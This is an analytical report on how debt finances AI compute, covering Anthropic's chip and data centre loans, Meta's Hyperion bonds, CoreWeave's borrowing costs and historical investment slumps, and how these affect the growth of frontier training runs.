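Broadcom gains from every TPU system that goes into service, so it has a reason to help. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

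The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders, which saves up to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI points out that part of that saving comes from the A2 lenders being repaid first, so Broadcom's promise is worth less than the full $660 million. Even the full saving is small beside the roughly $7 billion of debt that Anthropic's lease has to repay each year. Broadcom's support probably did more to increase the size of the loan than to lower its interest rate. Without that support, lenders put up only $4.5 billion, and nobody knows how much more they would have lent at 8.5% or 10%.

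### The debt behind five building sites

Anthropic also needs data centres for the chips. Fluidstack, another cloud company, will rent five and supply them to Anthropic. Separate project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion for these sites, and Epoch AI reports that they raised the money before construction began. The last column of the table shows each site's debt divided by its IT power.

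| Site | Developer | IT power (MW) | Debt (billion dollars) | Debt per MW (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Total | | 1,428 | 15.2 | 10.6 |

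If a building and its power equipment cost about $12 million per megawatt, the debt at River Bend and Meridian Arc could pay for each project in full, while the other three developers would have to find roughly a third of the cost elsewhere. At Lake Mariner, the gap would be about $1.3 billion. TeraWulf has promised to fund finishing the buildings there, so the lenders depend on it staying solvent until the work is done.

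Fluidstack starts paying rent at Lake Mariner as TeraWulf delivers each building, under a lease with an initial term of ten years. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. But Google's support for each lease takes effect only when that lease begins, so it doesn't protect lenders during construction. They charge 7.75%, two points more than the A2 lenders get on chips, although buildings last much longer. Epoch AI suggests the rate reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

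Together, the two sets of loans come close to funding all five sites in full. Filling the sites with servers and networking would take about $37 billion at Epoch AI's average cost, and the chip lenders have committed $34.5 billion.

### Meta's Hyperion

Meta used a similar structure for its Hyperion campus. Beignet, a joint venture between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl, owns the campus, and Meta kept a 20% share of the venture. 鲍 reports in *天量资本开支的“来源* that Beignet sold $27 billion of bonds, a record for a single issue. The debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, but the bondholders rely on Meta to repay them.

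It is less clear how firmly Meta is tied to the site. 鲍 writes that Meta promised to rent it for at least 20 years, but Meta's October 2025 announcement described leases with a first term of four years and options to extend. It also described a residual value guarantee, which protects the bondholders but would not oblige Meta to run any chips there.

The bonds pay for the buildings and their power and cooling equipment. They total $27 billion, or about $13 million per megawatt for the 2,064 MW that Epoch AI expects by the end of 2029, which is similar to River Bend. Meta would still have to spend about $54 billion on servers and networking to fill the campus, twice as much as the bondholders have lent.

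The next table separates the money that lenders have already provided from what has yet to happen before the three projects deliver compute.

| Project | Money raised or paid out | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chips | Part of $34.5 billion, with $24 billion due by summer 2027 | Racks have to arrive before each payment |
| Five building sites | $15.2 billion, before construction | Some developers have to add money, and all have to finish |
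| Hyperion | $27 billion | Utility has to finish the gas plants, and Meta has to buy servers |

### Why debt might commit compute

A company that pays for construction out of its own earnings can reconsider the spending every quarter. Once a project company has sold bonds to build a data centre, it has the cash and a duty to spend it on that project. It owes interest whether or not work continues, and it collects no rent until the building is ready. A half-finished data centre is poor collateral, so the lenders are usually better off if somebody completes it.

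Guarantees strengthen this pressure. Marc Boroditsky, the chief revenue officer of the neocloud Nebius, said their deal with Meta commits Meta to buy any GPU capacity that Nebius doesn't sell, which lets Nebius borrow on the strength of Meta's credit. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said capital markets "will always have money" for building what customers with strong credit ratings have ordered. Both spoke at a panel that The Information wrote up as partner content, and both work for companies that depend on investors' confidence.

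Epoch AI, which has no such interest, also thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion when it announced its building programme in November 2025, yet lenders put up nearly $50 billion. The company has grown a great deal since then, so it should be able to support much larger loans. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip loan as the first deal on a platform meant to finance more than 20 GW for frontier developers through 2028.

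That platform also shows how little of the growth lenders have committed to so far. At the price of the first deal, 20 GW of chips would cost about $690 billion. The $34.5 billion already agreed is 5% of that. Lenders have not yet agreed to the other 95%, and they can set new terms if they do.

### Why debt might make growth fragile

Those terms can change within months. Stan's *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (2026) reports that Applied Digital, a developer, paid 7% on $1.59 billion of bonds it sold in June 2026 to build a data centre for CoreWeave, down from 10% the previous November. Yields on CoreWeave's own bonds then rose. A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current market price, so it rises when investors sell. CoreWeave bonds that yielded 9.675% when they were sold in June yielded about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave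 Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). In late November, CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18%, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026).

Comparable US Treasuries yielded about 5%. If investors expected to recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default and wanted no extra return for taking the risk, a 13-point gap would imply a default risk of roughly one in five each year. Investors normally want extra return, so they probably think the risk is lower than that, but still serious.

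When bond yields rise, new borrowers have to pay the higher rate, but the increase doesn't affect computing power that fixed-rate debt has already paid for. Existing bondholders take the loss. Beignet's bonds, for example, yielded as little as 5.65% when it sold them and later about 6.95%, partly because Treasury yields rose, but Beignet still owes the same interest.

A neocloud that borrows $100 to buy chips and repays it in five equal annual payments pays about $24 a year at 7% interest and about $32 at 18%. If its customers won't pay higher rents, it can afford about a quarter less hardware at the higher rate. One year's improvement in price-performance would roughly make up for that, so high interest rates alone would slow additions rather than stop them. A neocloud is in much more trouble if lenders refuse to lend at any interest rate.

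CoreWeave hasn't reached that point. On 7 December it announced more than $9.5 billion of new funding, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, break down as follows:

- A subsidiary can borrow up to $4.35 billion, which it will repay first from a contract with Meta.
- The trading firm Jane Street, itself a $6 billion customer, is buying $3 billion of shares and warrants.
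- CoreWeave sold about $650 million of shares on the open market.
- A new customer is paying more than $1.5 billion in advance, which CoreWeave may have to refund if the contracts become cancellable.

Less than half of the total is debt, and the loan depends on Meta's credit. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that banks were preparing to lend to CoreWeave at about 7% with Meta's contract behind the loan, while CoreWeave's own bonds yielded more than twice as much. Robbins was therefore right about contracts with strong customers, at least for now. But a neocloud that wants to build before it has customers has almost no affordable way to borrow.

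CoreWeave also told investors that it has funded its existing contracts through 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*). If that is right, the trouble in its bonds should have little effect on the capacity it delivers next year. It would instead reduce the capacity delivered in 2028, because CoreWeave couldn't afford to sign some new contracts.

### How much the hyperscalers need lenders

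A hyperscaler can build without lenders as long as its operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in after running costs, exceeds its capex. The scale of hyperscalers' borrowing suggests that capex has matched or exceeded operating cash flow in 2026. The Bank of England expects them to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year and about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). But companies also borrow to build up reserves, repay older debt and return money to shareholders, so bond sales alone don't show that capex has reached operating cash flow.

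The bonds equal about a third of the $957 billion of capex that TrendForce expects from nine cloud companies in 2026. The Bank counts SpaceX and TrendForce counts four Chinese companies, so the comparison is rough. If the bond market closed and the companies cut capex by the full value of the bonds, they would spend 32% less. With price-performance improving by 30% a year, they would add about 11% less compute than the year before. In the earlier example with a starting stock of 100 units and no lag, they would add 53 units instead of 60, and the stock would still grow by about half in a year.

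They would probably cut less than that, because they could stop buying back shares or use their cash. They also have room to borrow more if lenders are willing. According to Morgan Stanley figures cited by 鲍, the hyperscalers' average net leverage (debt minus cash, divided by a year's earnings) is 0.5, against 1.8 for American companies outside finance. However, this ratio excludes leases that haven't started. Moody's and Fitch also exclude them from their credit measures, while S&P includes those it considers similar to debt. If investors began to treat all these leases as debt, the hyperscalers would look much less safe.

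### The Bank of England's warning

In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion and expects financing needs to rise further in 2027. It warned that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. The $4 trillion is not an expected loss, and the Bank did not forecast a cut in building.

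Its most important point for compute is that trouble at one borrower has become more likely to spread to others. Guarantees make each project safer, but many of the guarantors earn their money from the same boom. Broadcom would have to support the chip lenders if Anthropic stopped paying, and its own chip sales would probably be falling at the same time. Google is a safer guarantor because it has advertising revenue to fall back on. Nvidia backs so many companies that some investors talk of a "Bank of Nvidia", Faisal reports. *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* (Prior, 2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed in early December that its quarterly report would be late and that a board investigation had found problems with its financial controls. Nothing suggests that Nvidia can't meet its guarantees, but lenders who rely on them have a reason to look more closely.

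Large borrowers could still raise money for AI compute in late November, though some lenders seemed more cautious. SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt that month to pay for access to chips. Citi and JPMorgan were reportedly trying to sell portfolios of AI-related loans, BBVA was considering a deal to pass on the risk of about €500 million of data centre loans, and some private credit funds had become more selective. Banks also sell loans to make room for new ones, so this may not mean they want to stop lending.

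### Bloomberg Intelligence's downgrade

The clearest estimate of how much tighter credit might reduce spending is Bloomberg Intelligence's new forecast for neoclouds. According to 中财网, the analysts expect these companies to spend $754.8 billion between 2027 and 2030, down from an earlier forecast of $1.27 trillion. The earlier forecast appears to cover the same four years, since the drop is 41% and other accounts report a cut of about 40%. The analysts also cut their capex forecasts by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon.

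Prior writes that the analysts blamed financing conditions and permits rather than weaker demand. That supports the view that debt makes growth fragile, because lenders would be holding back projects that customers still want. But permits and slow construction are limits that lenders can't remove, and the accounts don't give a separate figure for each cause.

Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip designer Cerebras, called capital the biggest bottleneck in the AI buildout, but he also described long waits for turbines and switchgear, and projects in Wyoming that fly in electricians from Denver. These problems make each other worse. A developer that waits an extra year for power pays an extra year of interest before collecting any rent, which makes lenders warier of the next project.

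The cut removes about $515 billion over four years. At $38 billion for a data centre with 1 GW of IT power, that would have paid for about 14 GW, nearly the current total of all the sites Epoch AI tracks. This is far from a collapse, because the remaining $755 billion would still pay for about 20 GW. The world should lose less than 14 GW, because hyperscalers could use some of the chips, turbines and sites that neoclouds gave up. Little of the loss would appear before 2028 if other neoclouds have funded their contracts as far ahead as CoreWeave has.

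The analysts' cut for Microsoft is harder to interpret because Microsoft had already lowered its own capex guidance twice this year without deciding to buy less, and the analysts may only have been catching up. Investors did distinguish between the two groups on 7 December, when shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose while those in CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN and Oracle fell.

### What bankruptcy does to compute

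The consultancy Gartner expects about 80% of neoclouds to leave the market or be taken over by competitors by 2030 (ServerNews, *Gartner*, 2026). It also expects spending on data centres to far exceed AI revenue until then (Cooter, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, 2026). Even if Gartner is right, most of the chips already installed would probably keep running.

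In the United States, a company that files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 can keep operating while it renegotiates its debts or sells its assets. Core Scientific, an American bitcoin miner, filed in December 2022, kept running its machines, and left bankruptcy in January 2024. It later rented much of its capacity to CoreWeave.

Whoever ends up with the chips has a strong reason to run them, because electricity costs little compared with the rent the chips can earn. An H100e that needs 1.4 kilowatts uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. SpaceX charges Anthropic up to $25,000 a year per H100e. A rent 90% lower than that would still be more than twice the cost of the electricity, though staff, repairs and the building would take much of the rest.

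A change of owner can still cause interruptions. Lenders may disagree about who gets paid first, and a special purpose vehicle that owns racks needs somebody to operate them. It would also be harder to find new users for Anthropic's TPUs than for Nvidia chips, since far fewer companies have software that runs on them. Google or Broadcom would be most likely to find a use for them.

Unfinished sites are much more exposed, because a new owner has to put in more money before earning anything. The next table is for a data centre with 1 GW of IT power that costs $38 billion and whose finished value was also $38 billion when work began. The last column shows how far that value has to fall before a new owner does better by stopping work.

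| When the first owner fails | Spent (billion dollars) | Still to spend (billion dollars) | Fall in value that stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building half finished | 6 | 32 | 16% |
| Building finished, no chips | 12 | 26 | 32% |
| Chips installed | 38 | Running costs only | Probably 80% or more |

Lenders therefore have less reason to finish the building than it first appears. Taking over a half-finished building saves the new owner only a sixth of the total cost, so a modest fall in the value of compute could stop the project. If server prices also fell by 20%, finishing would cost the owner another $27 billion instead of $32 billion, and the owner would continue unless the value of compute fell by about 30%.

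A guaranteed tenant can make a half-built data center worth finishing even when it isn't worth filling with chips. Suppose a developer goes bankrupt halfway through a $12 billion building that Google or Meta has firmly promised to pay rent on. The lenders can spend the remaining $6 billion and collect rent on the whole building, even if compute has lost half its value. But the tenant would still have to spend $26 billion on servers to use the building, and with compute worth half as much, it would do better to pay the rent and leave the halls empty.

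## What happened after earlier investment cuts

Economists have measured how long past construction projects took and what owners did with them when funding was short. This evidence is firmer than predictions about whether a new owner would finish a half-built data centre, which depend partly on guesses about what compute will be worth.

### From decision to finished plant

In 1960 the economist Thomas Mayer published a survey of companies that were building or extending factories. Their projects took 22 months on average from the first drawings to completion. *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Christiano and Todd, 1996) points out that the first 7 months were spent on planning, which costs little. Companies spent most of the money during the 15 months of construction.

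Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott drew on Mayer's survey in 1982, when they built construction time into a model of the business cycle. They assumed a lag rather than estimating one. Every project in the model takes four quarters, and a quarter of its cost falls in each. In simplified form:

Spending(t) = ¼ × [N(t) + N(t − 1) + N(t − 2) + N(t − 3)]

New capacity(t) = N(t − 4)

N(t) is the total cost of the projects that companies start in quarter t. They cannot abandon a project once they have started it.

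Suppose each project takes four quarters, with its cost spread evenly, and companies start $100 million of projects every quarter, then start no more. Spending drops to $75 million in the first quarter after the stop, then to $50 million, $25 million and zero. New capacity keeps arriving at the old rate for those four quarters, then stops. Christiano and Todd argue that a project's first quarter should cost almost nothing because it is mostly planning. If the other three quarters share the cost equally, spending stays at $100 million for one more quarter before it falls, so the cut appears in spending figures a quarter later.

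Chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre and arrive near the end of the project. Published capex therefore gives even less warning of a fall in new compute than it would in either version of the model.

Petya Koeva (2000) used newspaper and trade journal articles to measure how long listed companies took to build new plants. The average was about two years in most industries, and neither recessions nor project size made much difference. Millar, Oliner and Sichel (2012) note in *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* that Koeva counted from the public announcement, so the two-year average leaves out any earlier planning.

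Planning a commercial building can take longer than constructing it. Millar and colleagues followed more than 80,000 American offices, shops, hotels and warehouses between 1999 and 2010. Planning took 17 months on average, or more than 28 months when they gave expensive projects more weight. It took about 25 months longer if a developer put a typical project on hold before construction. Equipment arrives much faster than buildings. In data on Italian companies, the delay was no more than a year for equipment but two to three years for structures.

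### Why owners usually finish what they start

As in the bankruptcy example, an owner has more reason to finish a project as the remaining cost shrinks. In 25 industrial projects that Robert Krainer studied in the 1960s, companies had spent less than 5% of the total cost after three months. A project at that stage is therefore almost as easy to drop as one that exists only on paper, even if the board has approved it and the company has announced it.

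Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, studied how a cut in bank lending affected companies' investment projects in India. Starting in 2015, audits by India's central bank forced some banks to set aside more money against bad loans, and those banks then lent less. Companies that depended on them started fewer projects but finished existing ones sooner. For each standard deviation of exposure to the lending cut, project starts fell by 7.5% and the chance of completing a project in any given period rose by 6%. Projects near completion sped up the most, while those that had just begun tended to slow down.

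Fernandes and Rigato's explanation is that companies short of credit value early income more, so they pay extra to open a nearly finished plant sooner. If AI companies did the same, tighter credit might at first bring a little compute online earlier. But the effect in India was small, and hiring more builders wouldn't help a company that is waiting for a gas plant or a transformer.

### The telecoms crash after 2000

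American telecoms companies built their networks for traffic that never came. An executive at Level 3, a large network builder, had predicted that internet traffic would double every three or four months, but it probably doubled about once a year. After two years, a network built for doubling every four months would have 16 times the capacity it needed.

Capital spending by listed American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to Doms's total in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. It fell by about a quarter in 2001 and was down to $49 billion in 2002. The Census Bureau recorded a drop of only 7% in 2001, but Doms suspects that the true fall was much larger, given the bankruptcies and the collapse in equipment makers' revenue.

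New capacity fell almost as soon as spending did. Long-distance networks around the world installed 36 million kilometres of fibre in 2000, 26 million in 2001 and 12 million in 2002, according to Laser Focus World's *Worldwide Markets for Optical Fiber and Fiberoptic Cable*. Installations were therefore 72% of their 2000 level in 2001 and 33% in 2002, close to the 75% and 40% for American capex. The two series cover different companies, and annual figures can miss a lag of several months, but they would show a lag of a year or more.

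Part of the decline would have come anyway. In March 2000, before most of the damage, Dunay (2000) predicted in *Identity Crisis* that American long-distance carriers would complete their national networks in 2001 and then turn to building within cities. Lightwave's *North American fiber demand to begin slow rise in 2004* included a forecast that annual laying of long-haul cable in North America would fall from 140,000 route-kilometres in 1999 to just under 35,000 by 2003. At the 2003 rate, carriers would still have been adding about 5% a year to the 672,000 route-kilometres they had at the end of 2000.

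The amount of fibre in the ground therefore kept growing, even for the local competitors to the old telephone monopolies, whose capex fell by nearly 80% in two years. These competitors had more fibre at the end of 2002 than a year earlier, according to the research firm KMI, quoted in Light Reading's *CLEC Fiber Still Growing*.

Much of this fibre carried no traffic. In June 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* put the share of active fibre at 5%. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* reports objections from OFS, a fibre maker with an interest in the matter. OFS traced a similar claim, that carriers used only 3% of their active capacity, to a March 2001 Merrill Lynch study, and pointed out that an average hides busy periods. Merrill Lynch's estimate for 2002 was 10.7%. The exact share is uncertain, but the fall in prices confirms that there was a glut.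 A fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures quoted by the Richmond Fed.

Some announced cables were never built. The American regulator, the FCC, listed two Pacific cables, FLAG Pacific and 360pacific, that their sponsors had decided not to build. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, but their networks kept carrying traffic while creditors and managers settled who owned them.

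Carriers had also counted some capacity more than once, as AI companies do today. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that carriers owned from those they swapped with or leased from each other. It concludes that there was too much entry only in swaps and leases, not in physical building. This finding is hard to reconcile with the fall in prices unless the glut came mainly from better equipment at the ends of each fibre. A leading system could send 20 gigabits a second down one fibre in 1996 and 400 gigabits a second in 2000.

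The official statistics for the same years also show that falling prices offset most of a cut in spending. American businesses spent 23.4% less on computers in 2001, but prices fell by 20.6%, so the quantity of computing they bought fell by only 3.5%. The next year they spent 8.4% more and bought 22.9% more computing.

### Meta's cut in 2022 and 2023

Meta's capex peaked at $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2022. When the company warned that October that spending would rise further, its shares lost about a quarter of their value in a day. It trimmed its 2023 capex forecast in November, then cut it in February 2023 to between $30 billion and $33 billion. The original forecast had been as high as $39 billion. Meta said it would build less while it moved to a cheaper data centre design that could handle both AI and ordinary work.

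Its filings show that capex fell to $6.4 billion in the second quarter of 2023, a third below the peak. Capex for the full year was $28.1 billion, down from $32.0 billion in 2022. Quarterly capex didn't pass its old peak until the last quarter of 2024, when it jumped to $14.8 billion.

There is no sign that Meta's AI compute stopped growing in between. The company finished expanding its research cluster to 16,000 A100 chips in 2023, and in January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. Meta attributed the lower spending of 2023 mainly to savings on non-AI servers and to project and delivery delays that moved some spending into 2024.

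In 2022, Meta wrote off $1.34 billion of data centre assets, about 4% of that year's capital spending, and cancelled several projects. At Temple, Texas, it demolished a partly built data centre and started again with a new design. Companies may abandon a building they have already spent money on if it no longer suits its purpose, and this could happen again if new chips need a different kind of power supply or cooling.

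Cancelling data halls around the end of 2022 may have left Meta short of space later. The halls would probably have opened in 2024 or 2025, and by 2025 Meta was putting up tents in Ohio to house its chips. But its AI plans had also grown enormously, so it might have needed tents anyway.

### The memory makers' cuts in 2022 and 2023

Demand for memory fell sharply in 2022, after people had stocked up on computers and phones during the pandemic. At the end of September, Micron announced that it would cut capex by more than 30%. It spent $7.0 billion in the fiscal year to August 2023, down from $12.0 billion the year before. In October, SK Hynix said it would cut its investment for 2023 by more than half. Samsung kept its capex at about 53 trillion won in both 2022 and 2023, and didn't announce a production cut until April 2023, after its quarterly profit had fallen by 96%.

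Lower capex could not have relieved the glut for a year or more, because the factories and tools were already in place, so the companies ran them below capacity. Seven weeks after announcing its capex cut, Micron said it was starting about 20% fewer wafers, and by mid-2023 the reduction was close to 30%. It expected to supply fewer bits of DRAM in 2023 than in 2022, which is rare because each generation of chips stores more on the same wafer.

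The cut in capex later reduced capacity itself. Micron moved idle tools from older production lines to newer ones instead of buying more. Newer processes need more steps, and so more tools for each wafer, so the company expected its wafer capacity in late 2024 to be at least 10% below its 2022 peak. The glut was over by then, as memory prices had started to recover in late 2023. Micron's capex passed its old peak in fiscal 2025.

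The companies postponed new factories more often than they abandoned them. SK Hynix began building its M15X factory in South Korea in October 2022 and planned to finish it in early 2025. It suspended work during the slump, resumed in April 2024 and set a new completion date of November 2025. Micron broke ground in Boise, Idaho, a few weeks before it cut its budget. It had hoped to have the first production space ready in 2025 but later said it expected the first output in 2027.

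Some of these delays now affect AI companies, because a factory that opened on time in 2025 could have been producing memory during the 2026 shortage. Demand from AI also grew faster than memory makers expected, so nobody can say how much of the shortage comes from the earlier cuts.

### Microsoft's leases in early 2025

In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a few hundred megawatts of American data centres. In March they estimated that Microsoft had dropped or postponed more than 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. Microsoft confirmed in April that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a $1 billion plan in Licking County, Ohio.

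Many investors read this as the first sign of a slump in AI spending. Microsoft's capex fell from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $21.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025, which the company attributed to the timing of lease deliveries. It then rose to $24.2 billion in the second quarter and $34.9 billion in the third. By the third quarter of 2026, it was more than double its level in the quarter when the reports appeared.

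The retreat was easier to see in the lease footnote. In June 2024 Microsoft had more than $108 billion of finance leases that had not yet started. A year later the total for all leases not yet started was $92.7 billion. Some of the leases had started, but Microsoft was evidently not signing enough new ones to replace them. Capex rose by more than half over the same 12 months, mostly because of decisions made earlier. The footnote was therefore a better guide to Microsoft's decisions than capex was, but reading it as a forecast of lower spending would have been wrong, since the total then more than tripled in a year.

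TD Cowen found that Google took over some of the sites abroad and Meta took over some in the United States, so the world probably lost much less than 2 GW. Microsoft soon ran short of capacity. In April 2025 it warned that demand would exceed its AI capacity beyond June, and in September it agreed to rent capacity worth $17.4 billion from Nebius, at the New Jersey site that DataOne then delivered late. The projects Microsoft dropped might not have been ready any sooner, since they were at an early stage.

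### What carries over to AI

The next table puts the lags side by side. They measure different things, so the middle column matters as much as the last.

| Evidence | Interval measured | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer (1960) | First plans to finished factory | 22 months |
| Kydland and Prescott (1982) | Start of project to use, by assumption | 12 months |
| Koeva (2000) | Announcement to finished factory | About 24 months |
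| Millar and colleagues | Planning only, weighted by cost | More than 28 months |
| Fernandes and Rigato | Time to build Indian projects, median | 30 months |
| Telecoms | Peak capex to less new fibre | A year or less |
| Meta | Peak quarterly capex to a new peak | 27 months |
| Micron | Capex cut to fewer wafers started | 7 weeks |
| Micron | Capex cut to lower factory capacity | About 2 years |
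| Microsoft | Peak quarterly capex to a new peak | 6 months |

A typical AI campus now takes 16 to 21 months from land clearing to first operation, which is close to Mayer's 15 months of construction and Koeva's two years. A cut in new building projects should therefore affect compute after about the same delay as in other industries. A cut in chip orders affects it much sooner, as the telecoms figures suggest.

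Telecoms is the best test of a general slump because it is the only one of the four cases in which nearly a whole industry cut its spending deeply for more than a year. If AI chip spending followed the same path, it would fall to 75% of its starting level in the first year and 40% in the second. In the earlier example, with a stock of 100 units, 60 of them new, and no lag or retirements, companies would add about 59 units in the first year and 41 in the second. The stock would still double in two years, although on the old trend it would have grown more than sixfold. The recovery could also be very slow. American broadband providers invested $102 billion in 2022, their highest total in 21 years by their trade association's count, but still less than in 2000.

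A glut of AI chips would differ from the fibre glut because fibre lasts for decades and chips for years. If only 5% of the fibre was active in 2001 and traffic doubled every year, it would have taken more than four years to fill the rest. Unused fibre loses little value in that time, and new equipment at each end makes it faster. A chip left idle for four years would lose most or all of the time it could have been used for frontier training. The closest AI equivalent to unused fibre is an empty building with a power supply, which keeps its value until somebody buys chips for it.

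Another difference is that carriers in 2001 had far more capacity than traffic, whereas the rise in GPU rents in early 2026 suggests that customers were using nearly all the AI chips available. A cut in AI investment now would probably begin during a shortage, which gives some protection against a crash in prices. But growing use alone is not enough to keep investment up, since telecoms capex fell by 60% while internet traffic kept doubling.

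The memory makers' experience is a better guide to how chipmakers would respond to a slump than to how chip owners would. A memory maker saves money by starting fewer wafers, because materials are expensive and unsold chips lose value, whereas the owner of an AI data centre saves little by switching chips off. In a slump, data centres would therefore keep running the chips they already had. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers would reduce production within weeks, and fewer new chips would reach data centres a few months later.

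The cutbacks at Meta and Microsoft are weak evidence of what an industry-wide cut would do, because competitors were still buying and both companies soon changed course. They do show that a drop in one company's spending is little evidence of a slowdown in compute. Meta's capex fell by a third while it was adding AI chips, and Microsoft gave up sites that its rivals wanted. A drop in spending at several hyperscalers in the same quarter, along with fewer new leases and falling GPU rental prices, would be much stronger evidence that the growth of AI compute was about to slow.

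## From the world's chips to the next training run

When growth in installed compute slows, the largest training runs may keep growing for a while, or they may already have shrunk. The training compute of one run depends on five things:

Training compute = S × d × r × T × e

Here S is the installed stock, d is the developer's share of it, and r is the fraction of the developer's compute that goes into the run. T is the length of the run, and e is the number of operations each H100e actually completes per second.

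These factors multiply, so a rise in one can make up for slow growth in another. Suppose the installed stock grows by only 50% in a year. If a developer increases its share of that stock by 30%, the fraction of its chips used for the run by 20%, and the length of the run by 25%, its training compute almost triples, even before any gain from better algorithms.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Those two companies, Google DeepMind, Meta's frontier AI division and SpaceXAI together probably used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that generate video or choose which posts and advertisements people see.

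Epoch AI published fuller estimates in September in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The next table uses the model results in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), in millions of H100e. The results include chips used for research, training and serving users, but exclude chips that a parent company rents to others.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
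|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 4.0 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.79 | 3.1 times |

The 2025 estimates for the five companies add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world's running compute, if chips took one quarter to enter service. If chips took two quarters, the five companies' share would be about 47%, still below half because Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips in service. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 18% with the one-quarter delay and 24% with the two-quarter delay.

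The five developers' compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 during 2025 while the world total tripled, so their combined share rose by roughly 40%.

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the more reliable ones, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, and divided the power by what each type of chip needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100e, only 6% less than the estimate based on power.

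The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo to investors in which OpenAI put it at 1.4 GW. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap, or the memo could be wrong.

The DeepMind figure depends much more on guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% overall. Meta's split between frontier AI and recommendation systems is no clearer, and Epoch AI calls its assumption "pretty rough".

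Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the intervals come from running each calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The analysts chose the ranges for those values, so if the ranges are too narrow, the intervals will be too.

No equivalent estimate exists yet for the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic have probably gained share again. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, according to the research site Sacra. Anthropic's compute grew less than its spending, because the company paid high prices for short-term capacity.

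In May, Epoch AI thought the two companies' compute might quadruple again in 2026. If so, they will have nearly 12 million H100e at the end of the year. If chip sales grow 2.5 times and chips enter service one quarter after they are sold, about 42 million H100e will be running worldwide by then, and the two companies' share will be about 28%. If their compute only triples, their share will be 21%.

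### Growing by taking a larger share

A developer whose share is rising can grow faster than the world total. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their compute grows a third faster than the total, so their share after t years is:

Share = 20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Before the end of the sixth year, they would need every AI chip in the world.

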